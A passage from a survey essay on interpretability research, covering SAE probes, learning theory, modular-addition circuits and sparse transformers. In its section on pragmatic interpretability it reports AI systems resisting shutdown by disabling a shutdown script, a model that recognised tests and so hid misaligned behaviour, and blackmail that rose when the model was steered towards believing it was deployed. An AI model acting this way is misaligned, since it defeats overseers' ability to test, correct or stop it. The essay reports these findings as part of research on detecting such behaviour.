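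Ordinary networks offer no such check, and exact theory is far behind practice, since *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* still deals with three-layer networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that the standard estimator is probably biased and that its guarantees rest on assumptions that the most interesting networks do not meet. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that the estimate depends on τ, although in theory it should not, and that the only principled value of τ gives unstable results. Its estimates for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters were only in the hundreds, which it describes as unrealistic. Researchers often choose settings by looking for a range in which the estimate stops depending on the step size. The absolute values of such estimates mean little, though the estimates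 may still be useful for comparing stages of training.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) make the most direct comparison with mechanistic interpretability in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, a task it learns only partially. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of its 144 attention heads and MLPs as the circuit for this task. Removing the subspace that records which brackets are open reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size hardly changed it.

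They then examined the loss around each component's parameters at 154 points in training. If the theory is right, a component that becomes more important to the task should also become more tightly constrained. They measured importance by how much the model's predictions changed when they ablated the component, and calculated how changes in importance correlated with changes in three geometric measures:

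| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own importance | Correlation with the median importance of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Average steepness of the loss | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Average steepness mostly follows a trend shared across the whole model, so it reveals little about a particular component. The count of constrained directions is more specific and is the closest of the three measures to the learning coefficient. But its correlation with importance was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, compared with 0.47 for components outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so the count does not rise. The third measure predicts importance best, but this is unsurprising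 because scaling a component's output slightly is a small version of the full ablation whose effect it predicts.

These results are a problem for singular learning theory as a method for finding circuits, and they cast doubt on whether it adds much to ordinary measures of curvature in large models. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the region around the trained solution. When Ji and colleagues kept their samples where the predictions stayed the same, the part of the estimate that goes beyond curvature was about 0.03% of the total at a typical setting. Directions like w⁴, which distinguish the theory from simpler ones, therefore made almost no difference at that setting. The count also kept rising as they raised τ, without settling on a single number.

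At the end of training, an estimate of the coefficient ranked the components much as ablation did on the artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text, and they studied only one model and one task, so the theory might work better elsewhere. But this was a favourable case, because the algorithm was known and the circuit had been independently tested.

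### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues more broadly for what it calls learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network's representations, weights and performance. In its view, developmental interpretability pursues the same goal with different tools. It points out that researchers know a network's architecture, data and training rule exactly and can measure everything that happens during training, so the difficulty lies in the complexity of the system.

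Some of this theory already works. For example, theorists have derived how the learning rate should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune a narrow network and use the same settings for a much wider one. This prediction is quantitative and useful, but it concerns how well training goes, not what the network learns to represent.

Learning mechanics would replace common assumptions in interpretability with results about when they hold: that features are directions, that mechanisms have a definite location, that few mechanisms are active at once, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. It would also explain how mechanisms form, a role like that of evolution in biology. Both would help with disputes in which a researcher's choice of method currently builds in an assumption. For example, if theorists could derive from the data that a model must store a certain variable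 linearly, researchers could restrict a search to linear maps without assuming the conclusion. But the paper lists a formal definition of the features that networks learn as an open problem, so the theory cannot yet supply the definition that interpretability lacks.

One complaint is that decades of work have produced no such theory. The paper replies that successful deep networks are recent and that established sciences also took decades to develop. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect a single theory. Zhao treats deep-learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. For instance, a theorem about very wide networks whose features hardly change during training may explain why training succeeds, but not how a network learns features.

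### Why a structure forms and what it does

A theory of the data alone cannot determine a network's internals. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly solves the task with two random digits. It does not represent the belief states linearly, although trained transformers do. The data and the ideal predictions are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from training.

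Even a theory that covered both data and training might explain why a structure exists without explaining its function. For example, it might explain why Llama represents the months in a circle without showing that the model counts months by ordinary addition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concedes that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and says it relates to interpretability as physics does to biology. Ji and colleagues also accept that loss measurements alone cannot identify which computation has changed.

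Such theories are more useful for generating hypotheses than for replacing experiments on trained networks. Researchers can look for the shape a theory predicts, then intervene to test whether the network uses it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies how transformers represent interacting agents, combines prediction and intervention by adapting activation patching to belief states, the kind of test that the original fractal experiment lacked.

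## The view that usefulness should decide

Researchers disagree about whether a trained network consists of latents, manifolds or mechanisms, and no test so far has settled the question. Some would rather choose methods by what people can do with them. The moderates among them still study the inside of models but judge the results on concrete tasks, while the radicals think that explaining a network from its parts upwards was the wrong aim from the start.

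### A change of course at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and found designs that scored better. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team calls this a tactical error. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a somewhat lower reconstruction error would let them do. The team has since given up complete reverse engineering as its goal.

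Its new projects usually start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail.

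In one case the simplest methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. (The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, made by OpenAI, still occasionally resisted.)

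The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's tests measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The direction might also have contained something about misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

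However, Lindsey's team came to this task through exploration. It steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment to see what would happen, and noticed that the model blackmailed more. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail more, so anyone optimising for the obvious measure, fewer such mentions, could have stopped too early. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but is wary of letting them guide the research. Google DeepMind allows for this with a period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that confirms what they found. Its best example supports using tasks to check results more than to choose what to study.

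### Weather without molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They regard a large model as a complex system, which has many weak, nonlinear connections and behaves in ways its parts do not on their own. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

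They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, since the account of how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin did not have to summarise the rest of Haiku. The weather comparison also supports less than Hendrycks and Hiscott want. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they calculate with equations that connect pressure, temperature and wind. Those equations describe a mechanism at a higher level, which is what some interpretability researchers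 are looking for.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers identify a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents a characteristic such as honesty, and then amplify or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest, more resistant to attacks and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. The method resembles sparse decomposition in that an SAE latent is also a pattern across many neurons. The main difference is that in representation engineering a person starts with a concept and looks for its pattern, while an SAE learns many patterns that people then try to name.

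Hendrycks and Hiscott add a list of disappointments. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers needed months to find the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The list also includes saliency maps, although these are not a mechanistic method. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

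*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published at Stanford, offers counterexamples. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisation method to find a record-setting image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. These results were useful, but they made models more capable and do not answer the complaint that interpretability has done little for safety.

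### Spotting harmful requests

The DeepMind team lost faith in SAEs partly because of an experiment that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in March 2025. They compared two kinds of probe for detecting whether a user's request to Google's Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the model's activations at one layer, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a few latents.

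They expected the linear probe to do better on prompts like those it had trained on, and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns. The unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's refusals, that were absent from training. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to put a dangerous request into capital letters.

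The metric was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
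|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop if the probe sees only the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |

The best single latent could not separate even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. The second row of the table suggests that the gap is partly due to the SAE discarding relevant information, since a probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction has every latent available and still does worse.

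The latents did help the team find a spurious clue in the original datasets. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison. That also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on those clues, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

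### A contest on 113 datasets

A single task may suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether a practitioner who already has five standard methods gains anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. This prevents a method from winning only because someone tried many versions and reported the luckiest.

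With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class up to 19 times as common as the other. SAE probes did not improve average performance under either condition. The researchers also corrupted up to half of the labels, which spoils the validation data too. In that test they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and again found no advantage.

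SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, and it did not fire on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. A relevant clue may occur anywhere in a prompt, and Anthropic's SAE probe used each latent's highest value over all the tokens. Its baseline did the same with each raw activation, which works poorly because a single raw activation seldom has a meaning of its own. A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

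score = Σₜ softmaxₜ(xₜ · q) × (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector v measures the property of interest, q measures how much each token matters, and the softmax turns the second set of numbers into weights that add up to 1. On a random sample of the tasks, the choice of baseline changed the result considerably:

| What the probes can read | Tasks on which the SAE probe wins |
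|---|---|
| Both read only the last token | 2.2% |
| The SAE probe reads all tokens, the baseline only the last | 19.6% |
| Both can read all tokens | 8.7% |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers tried hard to find a good baseline. For example, a latent for ungrammatical text led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression found such sentences too. The latent was still considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than logistic regression trained on the faulty data.

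Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Steering with latents

Researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour. One such method, difference in means, averages the model's activations on two kinds of text and uses the difference as a steering direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which the goal is to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents.

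They warn against blaming the SAE for the whole gap, because the two methods worked at different layers and had different choices available. How researchers select latents also matters, because the text that makes a latent fire may differ from what it makes the model write. Someone who picks latents by their labels may therefore pick poor ones for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that combines several dictionaries with several selection rules and gives methods without an SAE the same labels and amount of tuning. Without it, a poor steering result may reflect the choice of latents more than the dictionary.

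Smith and colleagues cite a negative result on steering from Wu and colleagues, who created the benchmark AxBench, and another from a team that tried to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's best-known demonstrations with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract latents and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They conclude that researchers should prioritize reliably predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internal representations.

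### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these tests begin with a known concept. Anyone who can already collect examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them without a dictionary of other concepts. SAEs have done better where the researchers did not know what they would find. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were studying why models make things up, and came across latents that fired on people and places the model knew facts about. Boosting or suppressing such latents could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know an easy one. The researchers found the latents without reference to whether the model refused or invented answers, so this effect is fairly good evidence that the latents matter to the behaviour.

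Auditing is a more direct test for safety. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to discover it. SAEs helped them find it, but they could also search the training data, a small part of which consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Google DeepMind doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal, though it still values the exercise.

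A few results favour SAEs even for known targets. One team found that SAE probes were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. Another found that, when labelled examples were scarce, SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for matching text. Smith and colleagues consider most successes like the second somewhat niche.

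The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are useful for discovery but that they did not justify the amount of research devoted to them. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a supervised probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when the same list of latents can be used for many different questions.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a more ambitious practical goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years. He feared this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

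As evidence of progress, Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found the flaw, and some of those teams used interpretability tools effectively. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 later showed that such tools can expose a problem in a commercial model that ordinary tests missed.

These cases show that interpretability can detect some problems, but the goal was to reliably detect most of them. To measure that, researchers need to know how many problems the tools miss, which they cannot learn from a few successful audits. Sonnet 4.5's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its auditors knew what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues also warned in 2026 that finding nothing in the J-space does not rule out blackmail. On this evidence, researchers were still some way from the goal shortly before its deadline.

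### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong. A real debugger lets programmers see at once that their assumptions are false. He thinks full understanding would help in the same way when a model's outward behaviour fits two hypotheses, for example that it is scheming or that it is not.

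Gao's other argument starts from his expectation that AGI will look very different from today's models. He therefore wants safety methods whose developers know why they work and can tell which changes would make them fail. Someone who repairs software by switching settings until it works can't tell when it will break again.

The experiments on probes give this argument little support so far. The interpretable probes were brittle, while the linear probe, which nobody claimed to understand, worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks. But a new jailbreak for the same model is a much smaller change than a new kind of AI, and SAE probes provide far less understanding than Gao has in mind.

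*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability takes extra effort, yet pragmatists judge it against methods that never look inside the model. The field then keeps whatever work improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk, since the winning direction exposed the problem without explaining how the model recognises a test. The DeepMind team can answer that a task may itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Whether the field rewards shallow methods therefore depends on which tasks it chooses.

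Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations of its features, and see how much worse the model performs. They can also check whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. He cites the much simpler circuits found in specially trained sparse models as a sign of progress. The DeepMind team would still judge this research by what it achieves on practical tasks, so the two sides disagree about what counts as progress.

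One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because being certain of an explanation would require taking account of the whole model to show that nothing elsewhere overrides it. A defender of ambitious work replied that pragmatic methods are limited in what they can achieve. If developers train or select models against a warning signal, the defender argued, they encourage models that hide what the signal detects, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

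A commenter on DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* connected this debate with Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. On that view, success at proxy tasks could give the field its paradigm. But this assumes that practitioners agree on which problems are acute. Gao wants faithful circuits and the DeepMind team wants safer models, so a success for one may not matter to the other.

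### A bad tool or a bad theory

The sparse probe's failure on harmful requests contradicted a prediction that depended on several assumptions. The model had to represent features as directions, with only a few active at once. The SAE had to find those directions. Harmful intent had to be a simple combination of a few of them, and the probe had to rely on these rather than on spurious correlations. Only the first assumption belongs to the theory of sparse features. Smith and colleagues suspect that more than one of the others was false.

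Some of the evidence clearly counts against SAEs. The linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly from the activations but less well from the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE lost information that was in the activations. The probe's success is, if anything, encouraging for the linear representation hypothesis, although it does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. The synthetic experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* is even clearer evidence against SAEs, because SAE codes performed worse than linear probes even though the data consisted of sparse features.

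The "living room" latent is harder to interpret. The SAE may have missed a concept of living rooms that covers both languages, which would be a fault in the dictionary. Or the model may have no such concept, in which case the latent was accurate and the researchers expected too much of it.

The theory also may not imply that SAE probes should do better. If features are directions that add together, a linear probe can combine them without a list of them. A dictionary should help mainly when there are too few examples to find the right combination, so the failure with scarce data is more informative than the failure with plentiful data. Even when data is scarce, Kantamneni and colleagues accept that a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage.

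Smith and colleagues argue more modestly, from the results as a whole, that no single failure means much, but that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. This is a good reason to invest less in SAEs but a weaker one to abandon sparse features, even though Sharkey dated the start of the field's crisis to these results.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the true features. If a probe on those features also did worse than an ordinary linear probe, researchers could not blame the SAE and would have to question the task or their expectation that sparse features make probing easier.

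## Whether explanations of small networks hold up and accumulate

Kuhn expected a mature field to offer puzzles that a capable researcher can solve, and standards by which others can agree that they are solved. Small networks are a fairer test of whether mechanistic interpretability does this than large language models are, because researchers know exactly which task a small network learned and can inspect every weight.

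### Addition on a circle

The best-known puzzle of this kind is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 is 1. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small transformer on some of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 112. The network first memorises those sums and gets the others wrong. Much later it quite suddenly starts getting the others right, which researchers call grokking.

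Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm behind this. The network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. In one line, its score for a possible answer c is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)), with ωₖ = 2πk/p

Here p is the modulus and k runs over a few frequencies that the network learns during training. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. The network gets the angle of a + b from the sines and cosines of a and b, using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

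A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from its neighbors. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.998. At k = 40 those neighbors score −0.61, so the two frequencies together give them 0.39 and the right answer 2. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), from the same month, derived the weights of a simpler network analytically and also described waves that reinforce one another at the right answer. It too claimed complete interpretability.

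The account also helped to explain grokking, which is how Kuhn thought an exemplar should be used. Nanda and colleagues used it to measure how far the trigonometric algorithm had developed at each point in training. They found that the algorithm grew gradually and that the network later removed what it had memorised. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the components responsible for grokking appear before the sudden improvement on unseen sums. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) then reused the algorithm to isolate the part of a network's output that comes from trigonometry.

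### Clocks and pizzas

The same year, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks solve the task differently. They named the original algorithm the Clock and a new one the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between a and b on the circle. The midpoint's angle is halfway between theirs, so doubling it gives the angle of a + b. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. On the circle of seven weekdays, it is 0.90 for neighbouring days and only 0.22 for days three apart, so the signal is about four times weaker. The Clock algorithm's signal doesn't weaken this way, so researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by checking which sums make a network less certain.

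A summary from IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, adds that some networks use even more complex procedures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can also contain several algorithms in parallel. The problem here is that the networks themselves differ, whereas with the 85 circuits for XOR, several explanations fitted one network. The 2023 account may well be right about the networks it described, but it does not explain how all transformers learn modular addition.

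*A Toy Model of Universality* extended the research to other groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the shuffles of five cards. The order of two shuffles matters, unlike the order of two rotations of a circle, so angles alone cannot represent shuffles. Representing them requires matrices whose products follow the same rules as the shuffles. According to the paper, Fourier transforms, the source of the sines and cosines, are specific to modular addition. The paper used the wider family of tasks to study the third speculative claim in *Zoom In*, that different networks learn the same thing.

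The title of *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) indicates that researchers were still looking for one description that would cover the variants. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) called the work on the algorithms very successful but described a comparable account of how training produces them as an open problem. Results on modular addition have therefore accumulated, and angles on a circle have remained part of the explanation, but researchers' view of how many procedures there are has changed.

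A proof might settle whether an explanation is complete. Running all 12,769 sums proves that a network adds correctly, but a good explanation should provide a similar guarantee with much less work. The formula for the Clock is not enough for this, because the trained weights only approximate it, and a proof must also show that the errors never change the answer.

Researchers have also had trouble agreeing on when a puzzle is solved. Stephen Casper challenged others to find the secret rule he had used to label a transformer's training data. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, the winners did not find the rule but made a strong case that finding it was not tractable. Casper marked the challenge as "solved", with an asterisk.

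### Stuck at 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a stricter test. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC acknowledges the earlier work on modular addition and groups but does not think the field is close to fully understanding these models.

It has spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each:

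h_new = ReLU(W_hh h_old + W_hi x)

For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The more practical test compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling given the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, adds the bits of surprise in the explanation's own checks to those in whatever it leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check adds one bit. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

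The smallest network in this family has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. Its decision depends on a weighted difference of the two numbers, with different weights in six regions of the input plane.

| What ARC had to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of the two weights is larger, in four regions | 4 bits |
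| That the two weights agree to 1 part in 2,048, in two regions | 22 bits |

The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network. The calculation also predicts the error rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this network fully understood. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible.

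The next network has 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimate roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure.

The third has 432 parameters, 16 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 95.3% on lists of ten numbers. ARC explained five of the neurons. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far, as they would on the list 3, 1, 5:

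| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the new number exceeds it. Two others compute roughly what the maximum would be without one particular recent number. If that number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, with an accuracy of 99%.

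Many interpretability papers would have stopped there. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The approximation errors also grow for more complex neurons. ARC therefore could not estimate the accuracy, and it considers the explanation incomplete.

One reader who took up the post's challenge found a formula, based on the two largest numbers so far, that fits four neurons almost perfectly. Another described how the hidden state moves along a spiral as it keeps track of positions. Both said there was more to explain, and one was asked whether the argument could yield an estimate of accuracy. Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on August 31, 2026.

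ARC has met its own target on a different kind of network, one with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. But random networks may be the easy case, because without learned structure the activations stay close to a bell curve.

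ARC's standard is very useful because it defines when a puzzle is finished. However, an estimate can meet it without explaining what the network does, and ARC concedes that "interpretability" may not be the best description of its approach. The method also needs a formal description of the inputs, which is available for lists of random numbers or board games but not for ordinary text.

### Making a network easier to read

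Other researchers change the network instead of the standard for explaining it. Leo Gao's case for full understanding relied partly on specially trained sparse models from his own research at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

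The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable overall prediction quality. Performance fell sharply when they removed the circuit and kept everything else.

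The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron fires on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

A circuit for nested lists provides stronger evidence because it led to predictions. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and the model closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If a nested list opens with two brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40. The model should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it does, even with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

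The sparse models that contain these circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable, though this trade-off improves in larger models. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. Even so, the components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, which would make the circuit hard to find for someone who didn't know the task.

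*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. This is a general worry because the search rewards any small set of nodes that does the task, whether or not the full model works that way. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. The objection is weaker for the bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the full model.

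### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether single weights have a meaning outside any chosen task. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those tokens. For one weight, the predictions changed most at the words "import" and "from".

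To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

where recovery is the share of the damage that the first restoration repairs, and inverse is the share that the second repairs. If these are 90% and 10%, the score is 0.9. A description passes at 0.75, provided it applies to no more than half of all tokens. A random description could score at most about 0.5.

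The abstract says that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. The main results, which cover samples of nonzero weights from the MLP layers, depend heavily on how strict the test is:

| Text used for scoring | Sparse (Gao) | Sparse (Drori) | Dense (Drori) | Dense (Pythia 70M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text that suggested the description | 37.3% | 21.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
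| One new sample | 35.3% | 17.2% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Ten new samples, reliably above the bar | 15.0% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The most careful figures are therefore about 15% and 10%. The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it held with four different language models as the writer, although the choice of writer changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. The rates may also be too low, because the descriptions could not express meaning or anything that depends on a long stretch of text.

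But a description that passes the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so we could have one for every weight and still not know the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not test the descriptions on a different kind of text.

### A language model with a known answer

In *Sparse Transformer*, published in October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built a testbed with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to fire on any token. A language model given a description of a neuron correctly predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

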